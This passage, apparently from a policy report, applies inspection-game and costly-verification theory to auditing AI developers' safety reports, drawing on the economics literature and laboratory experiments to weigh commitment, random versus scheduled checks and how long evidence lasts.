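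In the inspection game, even a small chance that the developer discovers the auditor's policy can be enough to deter the auditor from secretly committing to never inspect. Suppose the developer reports truthfully unless it learns that the probability of inspection is below 0.2. Never inspecting saves the auditor 0.2 per report compared with inspecting at that probability, but if the developer finds out, it misreports and the auditor loses 10. When the chance of discovery is above 2%, the expected loss exceeds the saving, so the auditor commits to inspecting with probability 0.2. A developer that hasn't observed the policy can follow the same reasoning and conclude that the probability is 0.2.

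Honesty is then an equilibrium, though not the only one. At 0.2 a developer that has seen nothing is still indifferent, and the auditor would make the same choice even if that developer misreported one time in eight. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr give a different game in which the leader cannot settle on a single mixture even though the follower sees her strategy 99% of the time. Two mixtures give her the same payoff when he sees them, and whichever one he expects, she gains by using the other in the 1% of cases when he does not see her strategy. In equilibrium she has to choose between the two mixtures at random.

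### Bagwell's objection

A developer may also receive evidence about the commitment that is occasionally wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise of this kind eliminates the advantage of moving first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, sets out Bagwell's example with these payoffs, the leader's first:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
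|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both move at once, the leader plays C, which is better for it whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is also C, so the leader gets 4. If the leader can commit to S and the follower sees the commitment, the follower's best response is S and the leader gets 5.

Now suppose the follower sees a signal of the leader's action that is right 99% of the time. If he is certain that she has played S, he treats a signal of C as an error and plays S regardless. But then she does better by playing C, which gives her 6, so he cannot be certain of S in equilibrium. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, both play C and the follower ignores the signal.

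Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on excluding mixed strategies. His example has an equilibrium in which the leader plays S with probability 0.99. Because she occasionally plays C, the follower can't dismiss a signal of C as an error. The signal is equally likely to be right or wrong, which leaves him indifferent between S and C. He plays S after it about 49% of the time, which is rare enough to keep the leader willing to play S, and her expected payoff is 4.99. As the noise goes to zero, this outcome approaches that of full commitment. Turocy's calculations show that such an equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time.

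There is also an equilibrium in which the follower ignores the signal, so the dispute is about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection selects the one close to full commitment.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with students in Berlin, using a similar game and three groups of 40, each with 20 leaders. Each leader met a new follower in every round. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders played the commitment action in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Under Bagwell's prediction, both numbers should have fallen as the students gained experience. The groups were small and the game was simple, but the results clearly favour van Damme and Hurkens.

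So far the leader has committed to a definite action, whereas an auditor commits to a probability. The argument carries over if each policy counts as an action. Suppose the auditor can commit either to inspecting with probability 0.21 or to never inspecting, and the developer receives evidence of the choice that is right 99% of the time. If the developer is certain that the auditor chose 0.21, it dismisses any contrary evidence as a mistake, so the auditor would do better to commit to never inspecting. As in Bagwell's game, the auditor therefore cannot choose 0.21 with certainty in equilibrium.

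The reply carries over as well. In one equilibrium, the auditor binds itself to 0.21 in all but about one case in 2,000, and a developer that receives unfavourable evidence misreports about 2% of the time. The auditor expects −0.212, hardly worse than the −0.21 it would get if the developer saw the policy perfectly. Such a mild reaction is enough because a missed misreport costs the auditor nearly fifty times as much as the policy does. (At exactly 0.2, Bagwell's argument does not apply. It requires the follower to have a single best reply, as Huck and Müller note, and at 0.2 the developer has two.)

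*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the defence to games with several leaders and followers. It showed that, ties aside, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation approximately survives small amounts of noise. *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) identified an exception where the leader must buy an essential input from a supplier that sets the price. An auditor that must rent computing power for its inspections might be in that position.

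The effort of observing the policy may be a more practical obstacle than noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader's action takes the follower even a little effort, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if he could not observe it at all. A developer that already expects a particular policy learns nothing by checking it, so it doesn't check, and the auditor can then abandon the policy unnoticed. The value of commitment returns if players are boundedly rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option but sometimes err. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) shows that, in contests, it can also return if the follower chooses how much effort to put into getting a more precise signal. An auditor can avoid the problem by publishing its policy, and whatever binds it to the policy, where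 the developer can read both without effort.

### Learning the policy from a handful of inspections

A developer that doubts the published policy can still watch what the auditor does. The usual defence of Stackelberg models in security is that an attacker can watch guards for months before making a single decision, but a developer sees only a handful of audits.

If the auditor inspects with probability 0.2, fourteen reports in a row go unchecked with probability 0.8^14, or 0.044. This is the shortest run that would be surprising at the 5% level. A developer that files a report with each of its four releases a year would need three and a half years to see such a run. During that time, it could not distinguish an auditor that was keeping its word from one that had stopped inspecting. This protects an auditor that bluffs, at least for a while, but an auditor that keeps its word may get no credit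 for it.

Suppose the auditor is committed to inspecting each report with probability 0.3. The developer is 90% sure of this but thinks there is a 10% chance that the auditor never inspects. Its estimate of the probability of inspection therefore starts at 0.27, above the 0.2 needed for honesty. Each unchecked report lowers the estimate, to about 0.205 after four and 0.18 after five, at which point the developer begins to misreport. Even if the auditor keeps its commitment, there is about a one in six chance (0.168) that the first five reports all go unchecked. A single inspection would restore the developer's belief in the commitment, because it would rule out an auditor that never inspects.

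Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, studied a follower who knows that the leader is committed to some mixture but has to estimate it from a limited number of past actions. He responds as if the observed frequencies were the true mixture. They considered games in which the leader has two actions, her best commitment is mixed, and her payoff drops abruptly at the boundary. They proved that in these games, once the follower has seen enough actions, the leader gets less than her ideal payoff, and the loss does not disappear as he sees more. In one of their examples, her ideal payoff is 0.5 but she gets 0.

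The inspection game meets these conditions. The following figures apply their follower to it, with a developer that misreports whenever the observed share of inspections is below 0.2:

| Past draws the developer has seen | Bound to 0.2: chance of a misreport | Bound to 0.2: auditor's payoff | Bound to 0.3: chance of a misreport | Bound to 0.3: auditor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | −3.36 | 15% | −1.43 |
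| 100 | 46% | −4.07 | under 1% | −0.37 |
| Policy known exactly | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |

When the auditor commits to an inspection probability of 0.2, more observation makes the outcome worse. However many draws the developer sees, the observed share of inspections falls below the true probability nearly half the time, and any shortfall makes it misreport. The auditor would do better without committing, with a payoff of −1.25.

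Muthukumar and Sahai's remedy is for the leader to commit to a mixture slightly inside the region where the follower gives the desired reply, and to move closer to the boundary as the follower observes more. In their simulated security games, the leader's loss from this margin shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. They also proved that a leader can gain very little by misleading the follower about her mixture once he has many observations.

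The previous section recommended a margin above 0.2 because the auditor cannot be sure of the developer's payoffs. The margin needs to be much larger when the developer observes the commitment poorly. If the developer judges by ten past draws alone, the auditor does best to inspect about half of all reports, for a payoff of −0.56, which is much worse than it would get if the developer believed its commitment.

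Real developers would probably be less naive than this follower. One that had read a binding statute would give it some weight, and would still do so after ten draws. The calculation is most relevant where the developer has no other evidence. In that case an auditor could help by publishing the completed draws for all the companies it covers. Twelve monthly draws for one developer, at an inspection probability of 0.2, give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.12. Pooling the draws for ten such developers reduces the standard error to about 0.04.

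### What no amount of watching reveals

A developer cannot see some of an auditor's conduct, however long it watches. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) considers a leader some of whose actions look the same to the follower. She can build a reputation for how often she chooses from each group of lookalike actions, but not for which action she chooses within a group. The follower knows that, within a group, she will choose whichever action suits her best.

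In his example the leader has four actions. She gets 2 if the follower observes nothing and 6.5 if he can tell all four apart. If he can tell only which of two pairs her action belongs to, she gets 3.5, which is a third of the gain from full observation.

Developers might be able to see whether an auditor visits but not how thoroughly it inspects. Suppose a perfunctory visit costs 0.1 and finds nothing, while a thorough one costs 1 and finds any misreport. A statute binds the auditor to visit with a known probability, and everyone can count the visits. Once inside, the auditor has reason to be thorough only if the chance of a misreport is at least 0.9/8, or about 11%. Misreporting would settle at about that rate, compared with 12.5% if the auditor were not bound at all. A rule about how often to inspect therefore does little to reduce misreporting if nobody can check how well the auditor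 inspects. In practice the rule would probably work better than in this example, because developers can partly judge thoroughness from how much data the auditor requests and how many people it interviews.

### When to announce where the checks will fall

If an auditor has too few inspections to deter misreporting everywhere, it may do better to reveal which places it has drawn. Edward Lazear made this argument in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), using the example of police on a long road. If drivers know how many officers there are but not where, each driver compares the gain from speeding with the fine times the chance of meeting an officer. If there are enough officers or the fine is high enough, secrecy makes everyone slow down everywhere. Otherwise everyone speeds, and the police would do better to announce their positions, since drivers will at least slow down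 there. Lazear argued that, by the same reasoning, pupils who find learning hard learn more if the teacher tells them what the test will cover, while stronger pupils learn more if it could cover anything.

In the inspection game, secret draws can deter misreporting only if the inspection probability is at least 0.2. If the auditor can inspect only one report in ten, a misreport still brings the developer an expected 4 − 20 × 0.1, or 2. The developer therefore misreports every time, and the auditor's expected payoff is −9.3. If the auditor instead announces which reports it will inspect, the developer reports truthfully on those, and the auditor's expected payoff rises to −9.1. An auditor that can inspect one report in five should keep the draw secret.

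The auditor with too few inspections has a better option than either. With the same number of inspections, it can announce that it will inspect only half of the reports, perhaps those on dangerous capabilities, and secretly select each report in that half with probability 0.2. The developer is then honest in the half that matters more and misreports in the other, for an average of −5.1. This works only if the developer believes that the auditor will make the draws, so the auditor still needs a visible commitment.

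### A developer that moves first

In the models so far, only the auditor can move first. Maschler's reason was that the inspected side cannot credibly announce that it will break its word, and Avenhaus and colleagues give the same reason. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, object that an offender can commit the offence without announcing anything. If the authorities can see how serious the offence is before deciding how hard to investigate, the offender has in effect moved first.

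The model is meant for cases like an oil spill, where an agency sees the size of the spill and then decides how much to spend on finding the polluter. The offender chooses a level of offence between 0 and 1, and the enforcer chooses a probability of detection. Detection leads to a penalty, takes away the offender's gain and repairs some or all of the harm. The enforcer will therefore investigate even without a commitment, and will investigate serious offences harder. An offender that moves first knows this and chooses a less serious offence to attract less attention.

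Leshem and Tabbach give an example in which the two sides, moving at once, choose an offence of 0.73 and a detection probability of 0.40. Working their formulas through for all three orders of play gives the following:

| Who moves first | Level of offence | Probability of detection | Enforcer's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Enforcer | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Offender | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

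The enforcer gains by committing, but it gains more by waiting. Committing reduces the offence slightly more than waiting does, but it requires far more enforcement than an offence of that size justifies. Leshem and Tabbach show that waiting is better when penalties are low, because the offender then reacts little to the threat of detection, and that committing is better when the cost of extra enforcement rises slowly. Contrary to Tsebelis's result, a heavier penalty in their model also reduces offending when both sides move at once, because the offender can adjust how much it offends and gains less from each additional offence.

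This result is consistent with the theorem that commitment never hurts, because the theorem compares committing with moving simultaneously, not with waiting. The result also covers only one kind of commitment, since Leshem and Tabbach assume that the enforcer can commit only to a single level of investigation for all offences. If the enforcer could commit to investigating any offence with certainty, the offender would comply fully, but Leshem and Tabbach regard such a threat as costly to establish and unlikely to be credible.

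The model fits incidents better than misreports. A regulator can often see how bad an outage or a data leak was before deciding how deeply to investigate. With a misreport, the auditor sees the report but not whether it is false, so if a developer exaggerates a score by 0.05, the auditor cannot see the size of the offence. At most, the auditor can respond to signs of it, such as a score that looks too good, which the next section discusses.

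A developer can also move first by making itself easier to inspect. Suppose it gives the auditor standing access to its logs and test results that it cannot revoke. If this reduces the cost of an inspection from 1 to *c*, an unbound auditor is willing to inspect once the chance of a misreport reaches *c*/8. At a cost of 0.1, the equilibrium rate of misreporting falls from 12.5% to 1.25%, and the auditor's expected payoff improves from −1.25 to −0.125. This is better than the −0.2 the auditor could get from a public commitment without the access.

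This works even if the developer cannot see any commitment by the auditor. The developer knows that inspections now take little effort, so it can infer that the auditor will inspect whenever there is much to find. The auditor can see its access and test it on any working day. Evaluators embedded in a developer's offices, described in a later section, are the nearest practical equivalent.

But the access has to cover the places where a misreport would leave traces. If the developer chooses which logs to share, it can withhold any that would reveal a misreport, and inspecting the rest will not deter misreporting, however little effort it takes. The developer also has little reason to volunteer access, because its expected payoff in this game is 0 either way. It would need another reason, such as customers trusting inspected companies more or a law requiring access.

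## Theory: checking reports when the auditor is not bound

In the inspection game, the auditor decides whether to inspect without considering the developer's report. Real auditors read the report first and can check some claims more closely than others. Economists call this problem costly state verification, in which one party reports private information and the other can pay to find out whether the report is true.

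*Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) traces the approach to a 1979 paper by Townsend about an investor and an entrepreneur whose income only the entrepreneur can see. The best contract resembles a loan. An entrepreneur who reports enough income makes a fixed repayment without being checked, and the investor verifies every report of low income.

### When random checks save money

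Verifying every low report is expensive, and later economists found that an investor who can commit to random checks may do better. According to Ahmadzadeh, Border and Sobel (1987) gave examples in which the best contract combines large rewards for honesty with infrequent inspections. Mookherjee and Png (1989) showed that random checks can also be best when the borrower is risk-averse.

The earlier inspection game shows how rewards reduce the number of inspections. In that game, a developer gains 4 from an undetected misreport and loses 16 from a detected one, so a bound auditor must inspect with probability 0.2. Suppose a developer that passes an inspection also receives a reward worth 20. At an inspection probability *p*, honesty is now worth 20*p* and a misreport 4 − 20*p*, so *p* can fall to 0.1. With a reward of 180, it can fall to 0.02. However, the expected reward per honest report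 rises from 2 to 3.6, so the larger reward saves money only if it costs the auditor little to provide, which might be true of faster approval for the next model.

Random checks are not always cheapest, even for a bound auditor. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework*, compared random tax audits with a cutoff rule, under which the authority audits everyone who reports an income below some level and nobody else. They found that random rules never do better than cutoff rules and sometimes do worse. When the tax and the fine are fixed sums, a cutoff rule is the cheapest way to make everybody report truthfully. Because the tax is fixed, people who report incomes above the cutoff pay the same whatever the exact figure, so they have no reason to understate it.

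If an auditor inspects every test score above a cutoff and no others, AI developers can still exaggerate up to the cutoff, and they may gain from each additional point. With a cutoff of 0.80, a developer whose model really scores 0.70 can report 0.79 without risk. A cutoff suits yes-or-no questions better, such as whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. The auditor would then inspect every report that claims an exemption and none that accepts the safeguards.

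### Why an unbound auditor stops checking

Cutoff rules need commitment as much as random ones do. DiGregorio and Paradisi (2022) point out that the case for a cutoff assumes the authority can commit to its audit strategy before taxpayers report. If the rule works, every report of low income is true, so an unbound authority has the same reason to skip its audits as the auditor in the inspection game. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, cite Reinganum and Wilde for the conclusion that full compliance is impossible in one-off dealings without full commitment.

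In *Auditing Without Commitment*, Khalil (1997) asked what contract a principal should offer when it cannot commit to an audit. The principal might be a customer whose supplier knows its own production costs. The contract must give the supplier a reason to comply and the customer a reason to audit. Khalil (1991) had explained in *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts* that the probability of an audit is a best reply to the probability of a misreport, so some misreporting must remain.

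Khalil also found that audits are more likely without commitment than with it. In the inspection game, the inspection rate was 0.2 with or without commitment because the payoffs were fixed. In Khalil's model, the customer also writes the contract and so can change both sides' payoffs.

The same reasoning applies to loans and insurance. In *Project Financing when the Principal Cannot Commit*, an entrepreneur sometimes lies about a project's return because the financier cannot commit to an auditing strategy. In *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment*, policyholders sometimes misreport the size of a loss, and the best policy overpays for large losses and, on average, underpays for small ones.

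A mediator can help when the principal cannot commit to auditing. In *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017), the mediator receives the agent's report and then picks a contract at random. The principal sees the contract but not the report, so it learns only part of what the agent said, and its remaining doubt gives it a reason to check. An outside adviser did not help in the inspection game because the developer's report contained no information for the adviser to withhold.

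### Binding the standards, the inspections, both or neither

A regulator makes promises about when it will inspect and about what it will require of a firm afterwards. Ahmadzadeh asks what happens when it can keep only one of these two kinds of promise. In his model, the regulator limits how much each firm may pollute. Each firm privately knows the lowest limit under which it would still operate, and closes or moves away if the regulator sets a stricter one. The regulator would like to hold every firm to that lowest limit. An inspection reveals this limit perfectly, at a cost, and the regulator can neither fine nor pay anyone.

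This example applies his model to illustrative numbers. Each firm has a number, spread evenly between 0 (clean) and 1 (dirty), which is the lowest limit it would accept. The regulator's benefit from a firm that operates is 1.06 minus the firm's number, minus the square of any extra pollution the regulator allows. A firm that closes is worth 0, and an inspection costs 0.16.

| What the regulator can commit to | Which firms it inspects | Regulator's average payoff |
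|---|---|---|
| Standards and inspections | A middle group, at random | Above 0.448 |
| Standards only | All firms from 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.448 |
| Inspections only | All firms from 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.448 |
| Neither | All firms from 0.08 to 0.9 | 0.418 |

**With commitment to both**, random inspection is best. The regulator sets a common limit for the cleanest firms without inspecting them, inspects those in the middle with a probability between 0 and 1, and lets the dirtiest close. A middle firm that inspection shows to be honest gets a more generous limit than if it had not been inspected. The regulator ties this reward to inspection because a firm that lies about its type can profit only if it is not inspected.

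The regulator loses little by giving small rewards of this kind. It loses 0.0025 by allowing a firm 0.05 of extra pollution, and saves 0.016 by skipping one inspection in ten. The difficulty is that the regulator has to honour the reward after the inspection has shown that the firm could meet a stricter limit.

**A regulator that can commit only to standards** might resemble the US Environmental Protection Agency. Ahmadzadeh notes that federal law fixes the agency's emission standards, while its inspection budget depends on annual votes in Congress. Such a regulator can still give itself a reason to inspect by announcing that any firm asking for special treatment will face an impossibly strict limit unless it is inspected. If the regulator then skips the inspection, the firm closes and the regulator gets 0. Inspecting is worth 0.25 on average for the firms between 0.4 and 0.9, so the regulator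 inspects them all.

Random inspection cannot improve on this. An unbound regulator will randomise only if inspecting and not inspecting give it the same payoff, so it loses nothing by inspecting every time. Inspecting every time also leaves firms less to gain from lying, so the regulator can set a tighter limit for those it does not inspect.

A regulator that can **commit only to inspections** cannot offer the reward, because after an inspection it imposes the strictest limit that the firm will accept. Ahmadzadeh's example is the EU's carbon market from 2005 to 2007. Accredited auditors had to verify emissions, but governments gave in to industry and issued too many permits. Without the reward, the regulator's payoff changes linearly with the probability of inspection, so either always inspecting a group or never inspecting it is at least as good as inspecting it at random.

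This kind of commitment can be worth less than commitment to standards. The regulator may be tempted to relax the common limit to keep some of the dirtiest firms open, and must then inspect some of them to credibly exclude the rest. The temptation is too weak to matter in the example, but it would matter if the firms above 0.9 outnumbered those below 0.4 by about six to one.

Without either commitment, the regulator still inspects, but less efficiently. If only the firms between 0.4 and 0.9 asked for inspection, the regulator could skip the inspections, set them all a limit of about 0.85, and get 0.33 per firm instead of 0.25, so inspection is worthwhile only if a more varied group asks for it. In the example, the regulator inspects 82% of firms instead of 50%. Ahmadzadeh proves that this pattern is best for the regulator only among equilibria in which firms divide into a finite number of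 intervals.

The unbound regulator inspects because it needs to know how clean the firm is to set the limit, and a request for inspection does not reveal this. If an auditor receives an exact test score and believes the score, it has nothing left to learn by inspecting. The theoretical model therefore applies best to an AI regulator that must decide what to allow, such as which safeguards an AI model needs. That regulator could copy the fallback by refusing every request for lighter safeguards until it has inspected the AI model. It might need only a small commitment, because Ahmadzadeh shows that if inspection is cheap enough to be worthwhile for every firm, a duty to inspect whenever a firm asks achieves as much as commitment to standards.

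The order of events also matters. In Khalil's model, the supplier has already produced the goods when the customer decides whether to audit, and according to Ahmadzadeh, this is why random audits remain necessary there. A developer reporting on an AI model it has already released is in a similar position to the supplier, while one that needs approval before release is closer to Ahmadzadeh's firm.

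Perfect inspection is a strong assumption for AI. Ahmadzadeh compares his results with a 1989 model by Banks, in which inspections sometimes reveal nothing. In the only equilibrium of Banks's model, everyone sends the same message, so the regulator learns nothing. The lack of fines in Ahmadzadeh's model is also restrictive, since the worst outcome for a firm caught lying is to close, which it could have chosen anyway. The inspection game, by contrast, relied on a penalty four times the gain to make occasional checks effective.

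### Repeated dealings and a predictable schedule

In one-off dealings, the developer cannot respond if the auditor skips an inspection. Achim and Knoepfle show that if the relationship continues and non-compliance tends to last, an auditor who is not bound can secure full compliance by inspecting at predictable times. Their paper first appeared in 2021 as a working paper of the same title by Wagner and Knoepfle; Achim previously published as Wagner.

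They have in mind cases like the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. By 2018, the US aviation regulator was letting Boeing certify nearly all of its own work. A fault in an aircraft's design remains until somebody corrects it, so an inspector may still find it months later.

In their model, a developer is either compliant or not. It knows its status, but the auditor can find out only by inspecting. Only occasional shocks can change that status, such as the departure of key staff or the arrival of a new system. If the developer is making an effort when a shock comes, it will probably be compliant afterwards. Otherwise, it will certainly be non-compliant.

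The auditor's best equilibrium works as follows:

- While the developer reports that it is compliant, it pays nothing and the auditor inspects at fixed intervals.
- If the developer admits a lapse, inspections stop. It pays a one-off charge and then a steady fine until it is compliant again.
- The one-off charge rises with the time since the last inspection, so that the developer does not hide a lapse in the hope of recovering before the next one.
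- If an inspection reveals a false report, the developer pays the maximum penalty.

The developer always makes an effort and reports truthfully, so the auditor knows what each inspection will find. The auditor inspects anyway because the developer would notice a missed date, conclude that nobody was checking any more and stop making an effort. The model assumes that this would be worse for the auditor than carrying out the inspections.

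A random schedule removes this pressure on the auditor, because when an inspection might come on any day, a day without one is not evidence that the auditor skipped it. However, an unbound auditor will randomise between two dates only if both cost it the same over the whole relationship. Randomising therefore saves it nothing, since it could always inspect on the earlier date at the same cost, and Achim and Knoepfle prove that doing so preserves the developer's reasons to comply.

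Random inspections cost less if the auditor is bound. The figures below come from applying their formulas to a developer that faces a maximum penalty of 40 times the yearly cost of its effort and has a 90% chance of being compliant after a shock if it has made an effort, with a discount rate of 10% a year. Costs are totals over the whole relationship, discounted to the start and measured in inspections.

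| Average time between shocks | Scheduled inspection every | Cost if scheduled | Cost if random and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.8 years | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 3 months | 1 year | 7.1 | 0.36 |
| 1 month | 4.5 months | 18.9 | 0.35 |

When shocks come once a year, the bound auditor inspects on average only once in 23 years of reported compliance. This low rate is enough only because the penalty is heavy and an inspection never misses a violation.

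An unbound auditor has to keep a schedule, and this costs more when shocks are frequent, because a developer that lapses just after one inspection will probably have recovered by the next unless the next comes soon. Achim and Knoepfle prove that as shocks become more frequent, the cost of scheduled inspections grows without limit, while the cost of the random policy falls. Commitment is therefore worth most where compliance changes quickly, as it may at a company that often replaces its models.

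In 2020, the US board that oversees company auditors announced that it would select more of its inspections at random. Applying the theory, Wagner and Knoepfle warned that this change, combined with weaker reporting standards, might undermine the board's oversight in the long run, because outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the board was still vigilant. They also suggested institutional remedies, which a later section discusses.

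Achim and Knoepfle's result covers only equilibria in which the developer always makes an effort and tells the truth. They suspect that an unbound auditor could not gain from random inspections by tolerating some false reports either, but they have not proved it.

### When violations do not last

Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2003) studied repeated dealings with the opposite assumptions. In their model, as Wagner and Knoepfle describe it, an inspection can catch a violation only while it is happening, and the other side cannot see whether an inspection has taken place. An inspector who finds nothing therefore cannot show that it looked, so some violations have to occur for the inspector to catch and thereby demonstrate that it is working. Inspections can be random in this model. Violations become rarer as both sides care more about the future, but disappear only in the limit.

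An AI auditor falls between the two models. Developers usually know when an inspection has taken place, because the auditor needs access to their staff or systems. A fixed schedule therefore puts pressure on the auditor to turn up, but not to be thorough.

Predictable inspections also depend on the auditor fearing what the developer will do after a missed date. *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) removes this fear. In this newer model there are no fines and both sides act only on the current level of trust, so the auditor inspects only when it wants to learn something. After each inspection, there is a period without any. If trust is high, the inspected party exploits it by making less effort, and the auditor inspects at random once trust has fallen far enough. If trust is low, the relationship may break down, or the inspected party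 may work to restore trust until the auditor inspects at a predictable moment.

An unbound auditor can therefore inspect at random, but only in equilibria where the audited party reduces its effort, much as in the inspection game. Making inspections cheaper can eliminate every equilibrium in which that party exerts any effort. The auditor then inspects so much that the relationship is worth less to the audited party, which has less reason to work for it. This contrasts with the earlier result that cheaper inspections reduce misreporting, and it depends on the audited party facing no fine.

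A bound auditor may also have a reason to inspect on a predictable schedule. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) examined an auditor with full commitment and a firm that cares about its reputation. According to Achim and Knoepfle, the paper found that random inspections are best for encouraging effort, but predictable ones are best for gathering information. A buyer of AI systems, for example, might want to know each January whether a model is safe, whatever effect the check has on the developer. If the developer already reports its status truthfully, an inspection adds no such information, and Achim and Knoepfle conclude that a bound auditor should then inspect at random.

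### Which misreports leave a trace

The case for a predictable schedule depends on violations lasting until the next inspection. A false report stays false, but the evidence against it may not last. None of these models covers how long evidence lasts at an AI developer, so the following classification is a judgement.

A claim about a model that anyone can download can still be checked later, because the developer cannot recall the copies. LMArena, for example, could put the public version of Llama 4 Maverick to a vote after the dispute had begun. Training a model on test questions should also leave evidence in the training data, if the developer keeps it. A false figure for computing power may contradict electricity bills, records of chip purchases or a cloud provider's invoices, some of which other companies hold.

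Other misreports may leave no trace in the systems that an auditor later inspects. A developer might switch off a safeguard for a month to save money and restore it before the auditor arrives. It might understate how much help it gave a model during a test, or report on one version of an online service and replace that version a week later.

Selective reporting is harder to classify. If a developer runs thirty tests and publishes the best result, that result may be accurate and repeatable, and only the discarded results would reveal the selection. When Meta tested 27 variants on LMArena, the site had its own record of them. A developer that runs the tests on its own machines may hold the only copy of the results and be free to delete it. Unreported incidents raise the same problem, since the evidence is usually in the developer's usage logs.

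The inspection game gives a rough idea of how long a trace must last. Suppose each trace has the same chance of disappearing in any month and lasts three months on average. An inspection due in *t* months then finds it with probability e^(−*t*/3). The developer is deterred if this probability is at least 0.2, which holds only in the last 4.8 months before the inspection. With one announced inspection a year, the developer can profitably misreport for about seven months out of twelve. Traces would have to last about seven and a half months on average for an annual inspection to deter misreporting all year.

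This assumes that traces disappear by chance. A developer that knows the inspection date can also remove them deliberately. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), a field study of fish vendors (described in a later section), found that hiding was most common where inspectors came often and on a predictable schedule. For a developer, hiding might mean deleting logs or restoring a setting.

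If a developer must preserve the settings and results of every test, an auditor who comes in December can check a report from March, so even a brief violation can be detected after it ends. This is better for the auditor than the situation in Achim and Knoepfle's model, where a developer can escape by recovering before the inspection. A complete archive would also make the announced schedule in Burnat and Davidson's simulation less harmful, since each audit could cover earlier rounds too.

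However, the archive has to be out of the developer's control, or at least protected against later changes, or the developer can edit it before each visit. An outside body could hold a copy from the day the developer files its report, before anyone knows what an auditor will ask. The developer could still leave things out from the start, and a scheduled inspection would find these omissions only if there were evidence of them elsewhere.

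## Laboratory experiments on inspection and uncertainty

In theory, an auditor that is free to skip inspections has to tolerate some misreporting, and heavier penalties do not reduce it. Researchers have tested parts of this theory by paying volunteers to play inspection games. In some experiments, volunteers play the inspectors and decide each round whether to inspect. In most tax experiments, the experimenter uses dice or a computer to select audits at a fixed rate, so the auditor is in effect committed to that rate.

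### Heavier penalties when inspectors are free to choose

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) tested the penalty paradox on 196 subjects. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment, run at the University of Leipzig.

The subjects first earned money in a quiz. Half then became inspectees, who could steal from one another, and half became inspectors, each watching one inspectee. A thief gained 5 points from each theft, and the victim lost 10. An inspection cost the inspector 5 points and earned 10 if it revealed a theft. A caught thief lost 6 points under the light penalty and 25 under the heavy one. Everyone played fifteen rounds under each penalty, with new partners every round. Half of the sessions began with the light penalty and the rest with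 the heavy one.

In equilibrium, the theft rate depends only on the inspectors' payoffs, so it should be 5/10 under either penalty. The inspection rate should fall from 5/6 to 5/25 under the higher penalty. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the fifteen rounds.

| Penalty | Order in the session | Theft: predicted | Theft: observed | Inspection: predicted | Inspection: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
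| Light | First | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Light | Second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| Heavy | First | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| Heavy | Second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |

The heavy penalty reduced inspection, as Tsebelis predicted, but it also reduced theft. In the regressions in Rauhut's 2006 conference slides, *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game*, theft fell by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15.

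The inspectors' reaction looks weaker in the first fifteen rounds alone, before any subject had experienced the other penalty. In those rounds, theft was roughly 12 points lower under the heavy penalty, but inspection rates were almost the same. Inspectors seem to have responded mainly when they saw the penalty change.

The inspectors also had little money at stake. According to the slides, a point was worth 10 cents to an inspectee but 2 cents to an inspector. At the theft rates in the table, choosing correctly whether to inspect was worth less than 5 cents a round. An inspectee who stole under the heavy penalty could expect to lose between 28 and 90 cents. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how inspectees behave than of how a professional auditor would.

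Rauhut and Junker attribute the results to bounded rationality. They simulated players who learn from experience but decide partly at random, and the simulation resembled the real data when chance had about half the weight in those decisions. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it because purely random choices would also produce the predicted theft rate of 50%, and the researchers chose the amount of randomness that fitted the data.

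Unlike the auditor in the earlier inspection game, the inspectors earned money only by catching thieves and lost nothing when a theft succeeded. Under the heavy penalty, an inspector who could publicly commit to an inspection rate would do best to inspect slightly less than 20% of the time. Every inspectee would then steal, and the inspector would earn about 1 point a round instead of the equilibrium payoff of 0. An auditor paid by the number of misreports it finds would have the same reason to let misreporting continue.

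### Changing the inspector's incentives

The theory also predicts that paying inspectors more for each catch will reduce violations without increasing inspections. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this with 200 subjects in a similar stealing game. Stronger incentives reduced theft but also led to more inspections. In both experiments people responded to their own incentives as well as their opponent's, whereas in equilibrium each player's behaviour depends only on the opponent's incentives.

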